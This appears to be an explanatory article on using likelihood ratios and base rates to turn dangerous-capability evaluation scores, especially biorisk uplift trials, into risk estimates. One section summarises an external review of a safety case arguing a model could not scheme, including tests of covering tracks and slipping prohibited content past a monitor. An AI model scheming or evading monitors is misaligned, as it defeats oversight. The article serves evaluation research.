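# Can likelihood ratios summarise the risk shown by dangerous-capability evaluations when base rates differ?

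## Likelihood ratios, base rates and dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and other outside evaluators also run some. A likelihood ratio, a statistic best known from medical diagnosis, is how many times more often a test result occurs when a condition is present than when it is absent. Doctors value it because, under one assumption, the same ratio works in a clinic where a disease is common and in a general population where it is rare. This would also be useful for AI evaluations, because nobody knows how common severe harm will be.

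### Scores, thresholds and the wish for one number

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer assembles a suite of tasks that represent the capabilities a malicious user would need, then tries to make the model score highly on them. It also sets a capability threshold, the level of skill at which misuse could occur, and maps it to a concrete score. If the model stays below that score, the developer can argue that misuse is implausible and that the model needs no mitigations. As in medicine, a positive result is bad news. It means the model scored at or above the threshold, while a negative result means it scored below.

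Other developers rely more on judgment when deciding how to act on a score. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are performance levels, set in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous capability. An internal advisory group weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for expert red-teaming or laboratory studies before making a recommendation. Microsoft's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), starts with benchmarks of general ability as leading indicators. A deeper assessment then uses qualitative thresholds to rate the model's risk as low, medium, high or critical.

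A threshold can also apply to something other than a task score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a threshold for automated AI research based on how fast a developer's models improve. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared on 7 April 2026, scored 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of ability. The company's previous frontier model had scored 152 two months earlier. This is an improvement rate of about 54 points a year, or 3.3 times the paper's reference rate. The threshold is 5 times the reference rate, so the result is negative. However, the calculation does not give the probability of the harm the threshold is meant to prevent.

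Regulators and developers want that probability. According to *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference of more than 100 AI specialists, the main goal of risk assessment is to understand how severe and how likely a potential harm is. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, evaluation findings should feed into the provider's estimate of the probability and severity of every systemic risk it identifies, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* takes the Code to require that providers quantify both. A provider that has a test score and must estimate a probability needs some way to convert one into the other.

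*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends a single figure, the "harmful capability uplift ratio", which is the performance of people working with an AI system divided by the performance of people working alone. A value of 5 means that people perform five times as well with AI assistance. The paper argues that the ratio can be compared across quite different tasks because it has no units. The uplift ratio is not a likelihood ratio, because both of its parts measure performance and neither measures how often harm follows.

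That gap can be wide. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with participants who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants and mid-2025 models, which found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work itself. CSIS therefore wants evaluators to disclose the limits of their results and not to present surface-level scores as complete measures of real-world risk.

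### The definitions, with one set of counts

Suppose an assessor evaluates 10,000 AI model deployments and then follows each for a year to see whether a specified harm occurs. The counts below are hypothetical because AI evaluation mostly lacks such outcome records.

| | Harm within the year | No harm within the year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Negative result | 200 | 8,100 | 8,300 |
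| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all units (here, deployments) that have the outcome within the stated window, regardless of score. In the table it is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by one minus that probability, so a base rate of 10% gives odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 9 (about 0.11).

Sensitivity is the share of units with the outcome that test positive, here 800 of 1,000, or 0.8. Specificity is the share of units without the outcome that test negative, here 8,100 of 9,000, or 0.9. The risk at a score is the probability of the outcome among units with a given score or result. For a positive result, this risk is also called the positive predictive value, and here it is 800 of 1,700, or about 47%.

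OpenAI writes that it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is another word for sensitivity, and precision is another word for positive predictive value. The condition OpenAI has in mind is having reached a capability threshold, not causing harm. Precision, unlike recall, depends on the share of tested models that have reached the threshold, so it can fall even when the test stays the same.

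We cannot safely assume that evaluations of AI models have perfect sensitivity, because a tester may fail to bring out what a model can do. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one-time attempt as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) includes test sensitivity in a mathematical model and treats the highest level of danger that evaluations reveal as an estimated lower bound on how dangerous the system is. According to *The Singapore Consensus*, tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

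A likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of a result given the outcome, divided by the probability of the same result without the outcome. A test with two possible results has two of them:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.8 / 0.1 = 8

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22

A positive result is thus eight times as common among deployments that lead to harm as among those that do not, and a negative result is between a fifth and a quarter as common. An LR of 1 would mean that the result is equally common in both groups and carries no information. Researchers have begun to use such ratios for AI. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates them for red-team tests, though its ratios compare hypotheses about how often a single trial produces harm.

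### From the ratio to a risk

Bayes' rule connects the LR to the risk. For any test result,

P(harm | result) = P(result | harm) × P(harm) / P(result)

P(no harm | result) = P(result | no harm) × P(no harm) / P(result)

where the vertical bar means "given". Dividing the first line by the second removes P(result), the overall frequency of the result, which is the awkward term because it mixes both groups. What remains is the odds form of the rule:

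posterior odds = prior odds × LR

The prior odds come from the base rate and the posterior odds describe the same unit once its result is known. To return to a probability, one divides the odds by one plus the odds. With the test above, whose LR+ is 8 and whose LR− is about 0.22, three base rates lead to these risks:

| Base rate | Prior odds | Odds after a positive result | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result |
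|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.889 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0808 | 7.5% | 0.22% |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0080 | 0.8% | 0.02% |

After the same positive test result, harm is almost as likely as not in the first population but very unlikely in the third. Among 10,000 deployments with a base rate of 0.1%, ten lead to harm and the test flags eight of them, but it also flags 999 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 0.8% of flagged deployments lead to harm. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on how bad the harm is, and for a mass-casualty event it may well be far too high.

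An LR+ of 8 multiplies the odds by eight, but it is easily misread as multiplying the risk by eight. At a base rate of 0.1% the difference is slight, since small odds and small probabilities are almost equal. At a base rate of 10%, the risk rises only 4.7-fold, and at 50% it less than doubles.

Medicine has many examples of tests with a good likelihood ratio for a condition with a low base rate. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, use the example of an eye scan for glaucoma with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%, which gives an LR+ of 20. About 2.5% of people over 40 in south India have the disease. With no other information, a positive scan raises the probability to about a third. Parikh and colleagues get 37.5% because they round the prior odds up, and they consider even that too low for a diagnosis.

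### "At or above the threshold" and one exact score

LR+ applies when the evaluator knows only that a score reached the threshold. If the evaluator knows the exact score, a different ratio applies. Let f(x) be the distribution of scores among units with the outcome and g(x) the distribution among units without it. The LR of an exact score r is f(r) / g(r), the ratio of the two curves' heights at r. LR+ is the area under f from the threshold upwards divided by the corresponding area under g.

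The likelihood ratio for any result at or above a cut-off (LR+) can differ greatly from the likelihood ratio for an exact result. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019) show this in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, using fasting blood sugar as a test for diabetes. They assume bell-shaped distributions with a mean of 99.7 mg/dL among patients and 89.7 among healthy people, and set the cut-off at 98. A reading of 98 or more has an LR+ of 12.0, while a reading of exactly 98 has an LR of 2.68. With a base rate of 10%, these give risks of 57% and about 23%. LR+ is larger because it pools borderline readings with extreme ones, which are far stronger evidence. On the same two curves, a reading of 105 has an LR of about 57.

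Something similar happens below the cut-off. A negative result as a whole has an LR− of 0.42, so it lowers the odds of diabetes by more than half. Yet for readings between 93 and 98 the ratio is 1.17, so a result in this range slightly raises the odds even though it counts as negative. The same could be true of an AI model that scores just below a danger threshold. Applying the overall LR− would then lower the estimated odds that the model is dangerous, when its score should, if anything, raise them.

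Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh say that the literature has long confused the two ratios. The confusion often arises with the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against one minus specificity as the cut-off moves. The slope of the curve at a point is the LR of that exact score, while LR+ is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point. The exact-score LR makes better use of the data but is hard to obtain because the exact distributions in the two groups are often unknown, as Fierz (2018) notes in *Likelihood ratios of quantitative laboratory results in medical diagnosis*. Ratios for ranges of scores are a workable compromise. A scheme with several risk levels, such as Microsoft's, would need a separate ratio for each level anyway.

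### Why the ratio is called independent of base rates

Each part of a likelihood ratio uses data from only one outcome group. In the table of 10,000 deployments, sensitivity uses only the column with harm and specificity only the column without it. Suppose the assessor adds 9,000 more harmful deployments of the same sort. The base rate rises from 10% to 53%, and the risk after a positive result rises from 47% to 90%, because that risk is calculated from the row of positive results, which includes both columns. LR+ stays at 8, because 80% of the harmful deployments and 10% of the others still test positive.

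Parikh and colleagues make this point when they call the components of the ratio "immune to the prevalence", prevalence being the medical word for base rate. According to *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era*, the main advantage of likelihood ratios is that they summarise a test in a single value regardless of prevalence, which makes them useful across different populations. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, on a test for a brain disorder, describes them more cautiously as "largely independent" of prevalence.

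The caution is justified because the added deployments in the example were "of the same sort", which the arithmetic cannot guarantee. The claim that LRs are independent of the base rate assumes that f(x), the distribution of scores among units with the outcome, is the same in every population, and so is g(x), the distribution among units without it. Every threshold then has the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere, and every LR, exact or pooled, stays the same when the base rate changes. If the scores within either group shift, the ratio can change even at a constant base rate. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge this for glaucoma, where early disease is hard to tell from a healthy eye, so sensitivity falls in a population with many early cases. In AI evaluations, a different mix of tested models could shift the scores similarly, and a longer or shorter follow-up window, the period after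 the evaluation during which harm counts, could move units from one group to the other.

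## Defining the harm, the unit and the comparison group

For the earlier table of 10,000 deployments, the assessor counted deployments rather than models or users, took harm within a year as the outcome, and compared the harmful deployments with all the rest. Changing any of these three choices would give a different likelihood ratio, even with the same test and scores.

### What counts as one unit

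A unit is whatever receives one test result and then either has the outcome or does not. In AI evaluation, it could be a model, a deployment (a model together with its tools, safeguards and users) or one user's attempt to cause harm. These units are not interchangeable, because one model's record includes many attempts.

Suppose half of a large group of models test positive and each model faces 1,000 independent attempts at misuse. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds with a positive model and one in 10,000 with a negative model. If the assessor uses attempts as the unit, models that tested positive account for 91% of the successes and 50% of the failures, so LR+ is 1.8.

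If the assessor instead counts models and defines the outcome as at least one success, the outcome occurs in 63% of the models that tested positive and about 10% of those that tested negative. Of the models with a success, 87% tested positive, compared with 29% of the models without one, so LR+ is 3.0. The base rate changes even more, from about 0.055% of attempts to 36% of models. Applying the ratio for attempts to the base rate for models would give a risk that describes neither attempts nor models.

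### Capability, uplift and harm

The outcome could be capability, real-world uplift or harm. A model has the capability if it can do the dangerous task. It provides uplift if people get further with a harmful task using the model than they would with other tools. Capability may produce no uplift if users cannot get the model to do the task, and uplift may produce no harm if nobody who has it wants to hurt anyone.

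*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines dangerous capability as a model's potential to advance an adversary along a path to misuse. It distinguishes this from realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent, the deployment environment and any filtering of the model's output. The study tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, measuring hazardous knowledge, resistance to manipulation, and how usable the harmful content was when a model did comply. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 12 models, but they give little reason to use a knowledge score as a proxy for the other two measures.

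The choice of outcome also determines which models belong in the comparison group. If the outcome is capability, the group consists of models that lack it, but if the outcome is harm, the group also includes capable models that nobody misused or whose misuse failed or went unnoticed. Many of these will correctly test positive for the capability but count as false positives in a likelihood ratio for harm.

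### Why a ratio for capability is not a ratio for harm

In an example with invented numbers, a test is positive for 90% of models that have a certain capability and 10% of models that lack it, so its LR+ for capability is 9. Over the following year, harm occurs with 2% of the models that have the capability and 0.2% of those that lack it.

The calculation also assumes that, among models with the capability, those that test positive and those that test negative are equally likely to lead to harm, and that the same is true among models without it.

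Imagine 100,000 models, 10% of which have the capability. The LR+ for harm then follows in four steps.

1. Of the 10,000 capable models, 2% lead to harm, which is 200. Of the other 90,000, 0.2% do, which is 180. In total 380 models lead to harm, and just over half of them have the capability.
2. The test flags 90% of the 200 and 10% of the 180. That is 180 + 18 = 198 positives among 380 harmful models, or 52.1%.
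3. The harmless models comprise 9,800 with the capability and 89,820 without it. The test flags 8,820 of the former and 8,982 of the latter, a total of 17,802 out of 99,620, or 17.9%.
4. The LR+ for harm is 52.1 / 17.9, or about 2.9.

If half of the models have the capability, the same steps give 910 positives among 1,100 harmful models and 49,090 among 98,900 harmless ones. The LR+ for harm is then about 1.7. The table also includes a case in which only 1% of models have the capability.

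| Models with the capability | Base rate of harm | Harmful models that test positive | Harmless models that test positive | LR+ for harm | Risk of harm after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22% | 17.3% | 10.8% | 1.6 | 0.35% |
| 10% | 0.38% | 52.1% | 17.9% | 2.9 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 82.7% | 49.6% | 1.7 | 1.8% |

The test itself is the same in every row, and its LR+ for capability is always 9. The ratio for harm changes because the make-up of the two outcome groups changes. Let a be the share of harmful models that have the capability and b the share of harmless models that have it. Then

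LR+ for harm = [0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)] / [0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)]

This ratio equals 9 only when a is 1 and b is 0, meaning that every capable model leads to harm and no other model does. When half of all models are capable, b is almost 0.5, so nearly half of the harmless models test positive. When only 1% are capable, a is about 0.09, because most of the harm comes from models that lack the capability, and the test can't pick them out. With these rates of harm, the ratio never rises much above 2.9, whatever share of models is capable.

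Someone who overlooked the difference might multiply the odds of harm by 9. At a base rate of 0.38%, this would give a risk of 3.3% after a positive result, three times the true figure of 1.1%. A risk of 3.3% is also impossible, because the risk would be 2% even if the assessor knew for certain that the model had the capability.

The assumption can fail in ways that lower or raise the ratio. Developers test models partly to decide which ones need safeguards, so a positive result may lead to safeguards that make harm less likely. If safeguards halved the harm from every model that tested positive, the LR+ for harm in the 10% case would fall from 2.9 to about 2.0, and a useful test would look worse because people had acted on it. A high score may also show that a model is unusually skilled, and so more dangerous than other models with the same capability, which would raise the ratio.

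### Weighing a real safety case

The illustration gives exact rates for every step. Reviewers of real evaluations have to judge the steps without such rates, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind's case argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The evidence included the model's poor performance on tests of stealth and of situational awareness (roughly, what a model knows about itself and its setting, and how it uses that knowledge). Because these results were negative, the question was how far they should lower the odds of danger.

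For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. An LR expresses this comparison as a number. They judged separately whether the tests were a reasonable proxy for the ability in question, whether the model had really performed poorly on them, and whether the result would transfer to deployment.

Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. Most of that support came from two tests, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and another in which it had to get prohibited content past a monitoring system. They found only weak support for the claim that the model lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. The model could fail the same tests and still have that stealth if the tests were too narrow, or if tools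 and other software around the deployed model made it more capable. Their verdicts on situational awareness were also weaker for deployment than for the tests.

The reviewers did not report numerical ratios in their main text because they considered the input probabilities highly subjective. The pieces of evidence also overlapped, and more precise arithmetic would not settle the main disputes, which were about what the tests measured and whether the results would transfer.

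The overlap between tasks could by itself make a calculation badly wrong. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks were variations on one pattern, in which the model had to realise that it could not finish without changing a configuration file. If failing one such task halves the odds that a model has situational awareness, an analyst who treated nine failures as independent would divide the odds by 512. If the tasks are near-copies, dividing by a little more than 2 would be closer to the truth.

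Still, without numbers, "weak" support could mean an LR of 0.9 or of 0.5. If the prior probability of danger is 10%, an LR of 0.9 lowers it to about 9%, and an LR of 0.5 lowers it to about 5%. A decision-maker has to interpret the word as a number, and may know less about the evidence than the reviewers did. The reviewers could have made that judgment themselves by reporting a wide range for the transfer step, separately from the test results.

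### What biorisk evaluations measure

Inferring real-world risk from test results is especially uncertain in biology, where much of the work is physical. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines how eight AI companies tested whether a model could help amateurs develop biological weapons. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already matched or passed expert scores on most of the public question sets.

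Ho and Berg regard a low score on such tests as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score as "highly ambiguous". Likelihood ratios can express this asymmetry. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of models that could really help an amateur score high, but so do 70% of models that could not. LR+ is then 0.99 / 0.70, or 1.4, and LR− is 0.01 / 0.30, or 0.03. With these figures, a low score is strong evidence of safety, but a high score should barely change the assessor's estimate of the risk.

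High scores are ambiguous because the questions leave out much of the work of making a bioweapon. Sceptics about AI-enabled bioweapons argue that this work takes hands-on skill, which people acquire by doing experiments, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is hard to set up unnoticed. Text-based tests barely measure either. Ho and Berg think that sceptics may overstate the importance of hands-on skill. They also largely agree with Anthropic's decision to adopt stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model, because the evidence could not rule out the danger. They argue that evaluators would probably need physical trials with human participants to reduce the uncertainty.

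### From high scores to the laboratory

The laboratory study that CSIS cited was one such trial, and it took place that summer. By then, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a co-author of the trial, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), recalls that it was still unclear whether AI could help a novice perform laboratory tasks they couldn't do without it.

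Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025 (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The researchers chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks and had access to versions without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence.

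The main outcome was whether a person completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. People with AI did somewhat better at cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they tended to get further through the steps of each procedure.

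Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit, though an effect much above 2.6 looks unlikely.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The team's summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect, and notes modest signs of a benefit. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so it could not have measured a person's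 chance of making a weapon even if it had found a clear effect on the tasks.

The trial weakens the inference from high scores to large uplift, but it does not provide an LR for that inference because every model in it scored high. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how often models that give real uplift score high and how often models that give none do. That would take trials with many models, including weak ones. The section "Estimating the ratio from evaluation results" covers the counts required.

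### On-screen uplift and the choice of baseline

The result is different when the outcome is a correct answer on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with language models, who were therefore right about three and a half times as often. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio.

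That is still far more than the factor of 1.4 in the laboratory. The two studies used different participants and tasks, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure how much of the on-screen uplift is lost in the laboratory. But a test that predicts on-screen uplift well could easily have a much lower LR for laboratory uplift, so an assessor has to specify which kind of uplift the ratio is for.

The meaning of "no uplift" also depends on what the comparison group had to work with, so the assessor has to state this. AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of problems, a long virology design task, where the average score was 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given all participants the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If supplying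 the paper explains the result, the same model can give large uplift over an ordinary internet search and none over a search by someone who already has the right paper.

A later reanalysis of the laboratory trial shows how quickly a finding about uplift may become outdated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the transcripts and notebooks of the participants with AI, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to choose the right fragments, which they could do entirely on a computer. According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. But many of them had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right fragments in their final attempt, 29 of these also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

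Twelve successes would be a rate of 21% if 56 people had been ready for the hands-on stage, but only 29 were, so the rate is 41%. Lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and bad advice from the models was a larger one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that future trials could show more uplift. Any link between high scores and low uplift that held in mid-2025 may already have weakened.

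### Measuring uplift directly

If scores are a poor guide to uplift, evaluators could measure uplift directly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, which proposed the uplift ratio discussed earlier, recommends comparing at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-only condition shows whether the people contribute anything or only pass on the model's answers.

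Novices may even reduce a model's performance. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. These results came from different models, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often beat the novices they were assisting. A study that tests only people with and without AI would therefore miss much of what the model can do, and could understate the uplift available to a more skilled user.

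The paper also treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm, which reverses the usual priority in research. It recommends a sample large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and gives a factor of 5 as an example. A researcher who finds no significant difference should then test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. The laboratory trial did better by that standard than its low power suggests, because its interval for a typical task ends well below 5. Whether a factor of 2.6 would be acceptable still depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed without help.

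A high baseline can also limit how large the ratio gets. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic's threshold for one planning trial was a fivefold uplift over a baseline of 25%. No model could have reached it if scores were capped at 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. If the baseline is zero, the ratio becomes infinite as soon as one assisted person succeeds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats this as a warning that the model has created a new capability, but in a small study it could also mean that too few unassisted people took part for any to succeed. Researchers should publish both success rates along with the ratio.

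Direct measurement still relies on proxies, because researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. They give volunteers safer tasks instead, and have to show that success on these predicts success on similar ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests, as an example, that a proxy should explain at least 25% of the variation in performance on tasks that were not used to fit the prediction, which could leave up to three quarters unexplained. Human trials can also take months, so the paper proposes forecasting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores, with trials as spot checks. This again means inferring uplift from scores, but with trial data to check the inference. Fitting such a forecast would take trials of many models.

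Uplift studies are still the better basis for a ratio about uplift, provided the assessor fixes the definitions before looking at the results. For example, the unit could be a publicly released model with its usual tools and safeguards, and a positive result could be a score above the expert average on a named virology test. The outcome could be that novices with the model complete a specified laboratory procedure within a stated period at least twice as often as novices with the internet alone. The comparison group would then be every released model that went through the same trial without producing that uplift, including those that scored above the experts. The ratio would apply to laboratory uplift for novices, so an estimate of harm would also need the rates at which people attempt an attack and succeed, with and without that uplift.

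## Deciding which quantity should stay constant

Clear definitions make a likelihood ratio meaningful in the setting where the assessor estimated it. To use it in another setting, the assessor must also assume that the ratio stays the same there. But it seems just as natural to assume that a given score, such as 80, carries the same risk in both settings. These two assumptions contradict each other if the base rates differ.

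### Why the ratio and the risk cannot both stay constant

Dividing both sides of the odds form of Bayes' rule by the prior odds gives

LR = odds of harm at the score / odds of harm overall

The top of this fraction is the risk at the score and the bottom is the base rate, both expressed as odds. When the base rate rises, the bottom grows, so the LR must fall, the risk at the score must rise, or both. However good the test is, the two can't both stay constant, except at scores where the risk is exactly 0 or 1, because the odds there are zero or infinite whatever the base rate.

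Suppose harm follows in 18% of units that test positive and 2% of units that test negative. In one population, 20% of units test positive, so the base rate of harm is 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 2%, or 5.2%. In another population, 60% test positive. If each result carries the same risk in both populations, the base rate in the second is 0.6 × 18% + 0.4 × 2%, or 11.6%.

A risk of 18% corresponds to odds of 0.2195, and the two base rates correspond to odds of 0.0549 and 0.1312. LR+ is therefore 0.2195 / 0.0549, or 4.0, in the original population and 0.2195 / 0.1312, or 1.7, in the new one. A positive result carries the same risk in both populations, but LR+ is less than half as large in the new one because most of the additional positives are harmless. The share of harmless units that test positive is 17% in the original population and 56% in the new one.

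If LR+ had stayed at 4.0 while the base rate rose to 11.6%, the odds after a positive result would be 0.1312 × 4.0, or 0.525, which is a risk of about 34%, nearly twice the original 18%.

| | Original population | New population, same risks | New population, same LRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Share testing positive | 20% | 60% | 23% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 93% | 69% |
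| Specificity | 83% | 44% | 83% |
| LR+ | 4.0 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| LR− | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Risk after a positive result | 18% | 18% | 34% |
| Risk after a negative result | 2% | 2% | 4.7% |

An assessor who assumed a constant ratio when the risks had stayed constant would report 34% instead of 18%. The opposite mistake, reporting 18% instead of 34%, is more dangerous here. Medical writing that classes LR+ and LR− as unaffected by prevalence, such as *A Software Tool for Calculating the Uncertainty of Diagnostic Accuracy Measures*, assumes a constant ratio, as in the right-hand column.

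### When the outcome produces the score

The better choice depends largely on what causes what. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) consider a cause, its effect, and the mechanism that turns one into the other. They assume that the mechanism is independent of how common each cause is, so a change in the causes gives no reason to expect a change in the mechanism. In one of their examples, handwritten digit recognition, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. If people began to write more 7s, their 7s would presumably look the same as before, but an ambiguous scrawl would be more likely to be a 7.

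Diagnosis works in the same direction, because a disease produces symptoms and the doctor reasons back from them. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a program trained in August to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January it flags 5% of patients. During an outbreak like this, anyone with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia, but the signs of pneumonia may not change. Machine-learning researchers use the term label shift when an outcome becomes more or less common but the distribution of observations within each outcome group stays the same.

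Under label shift, it is natural to assume that the likelihood ratio stays constant. Lipton and colleagues show that this constancy extends to anything a fixed rule calculates from the observations. An AI evaluation reduces long transcripts to a score and compares the score with a threshold, so if label shift holds for the transcripts, it also holds for the score and for the positive or negative result.

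The same result allows an assessor to estimate a base rate without observing any outcomes in the new setting. For a test with two results,

share testing positive = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

The test above has a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 83% in the original population. If these stay constant and 60% of units in a new population test positive, the equation gives a base rate of 82%, and the risk after a positive result is 95%. Under constant risk, the same 60% gave a base rate of 11.6% and a risk of 18%. The share of positives alone is not enough to tell which answer is right.

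### When the score measures a cause of later harm

Doctors who predict a future event from its causes reason in the other direction. For example, age and cholesterol contribute to later heart attacks. A specialist hospital sees more high-risk patients than a general practitioner does, but two patients with the same risk factors may well have the same chance of a heart attack in either place. Machine-learning researchers call it covariate shift when the distribution of scores changes but the risk at each score stays the same.

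Van Amsterdam (2024) fits both kinds of shift into a single framework in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. He defines a change in case-mix as a change in how common the causes are. In diagnosis the cause is the disease, so sensitivity and specificity stay constant and the risk at each score changes. In prognosis the causes are the patient's characteristics, so the risk at each score stays constant while sensitivity and specificity change. The section "Testing stability against recorded outcomes" covers his comparison of the two kinds of prediction in published studies.

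Even if the risk at each exact score stays constant, the risk after a positive result can change, because a positive result pools many scores. For example, scores from 60 to 79 might carry a risk of 10% and scores of 80 or more a risk of 30%, with both counting as positive. If the share of positives in the lower range falls from 60% to 40%, the pooled risk rises from 18% to 22%, even though the risk within each range is unchanged. Label shift does not cause this problem, since the spread of scores within each outcome group is fixed. An assessor who relies on constant risk should therefore report it for narrow ranges of scores.

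The estimated risk may also be wrong at scores that were rare in the original data. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a prediction rule fitted to limited data may work well where most of those data lie and poorly elsewhere, even if the true relationship is constant. New AI models often score higher than any model in the existing record. If no earlier model scored above 80, the record is of little help in estimating the risk at a score of 95, even if the true risk at that score is constant.

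### How units enter the records

In *Properties of Diagnostic Data Distributions*, Dawid (1976) argued that statisticians paid too much attention to how often symptoms occur in each disease and should study the probability of disease given the symptoms. One of his reasons was that medical records don't contain a random sample of patients. He found that, under reasonable conditions, this selection does not bias the probability of disease given the symptoms. His argument counts against always relying on constant LRs for diagnosis, although the causal direction, from disease to symptoms, would suggest doing so.

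These positions are compatible, because a base rate can change for different reasons. An outbreak raises it by giving more people the disease, while a hospital that admits people with severe symptoms has a higher base rate because it selects on symptoms. If sick and healthy people with the same symptoms are equally likely to be admitted, the risk at each symptom level is the same inside the hospital as outside, but the LR differs. This is a covariate shift even though the disease causes the symptoms.

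Dawid's distinction survives in machine learning. According to *Joint discriminative–generative modelling based on statistical tests for classification* (2010), what he called the sampling and diagnostic paradigms are now known as generative and discriminative approaches. They split the same joint distribution in two ways:

P(score, outcome) = P(score | outcome) × P(outcome)

P(score, outcome) = P(outcome | score) × P(score)

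Label shift changes only the last term of the first line, and covariate shift changes only the last term of the second.

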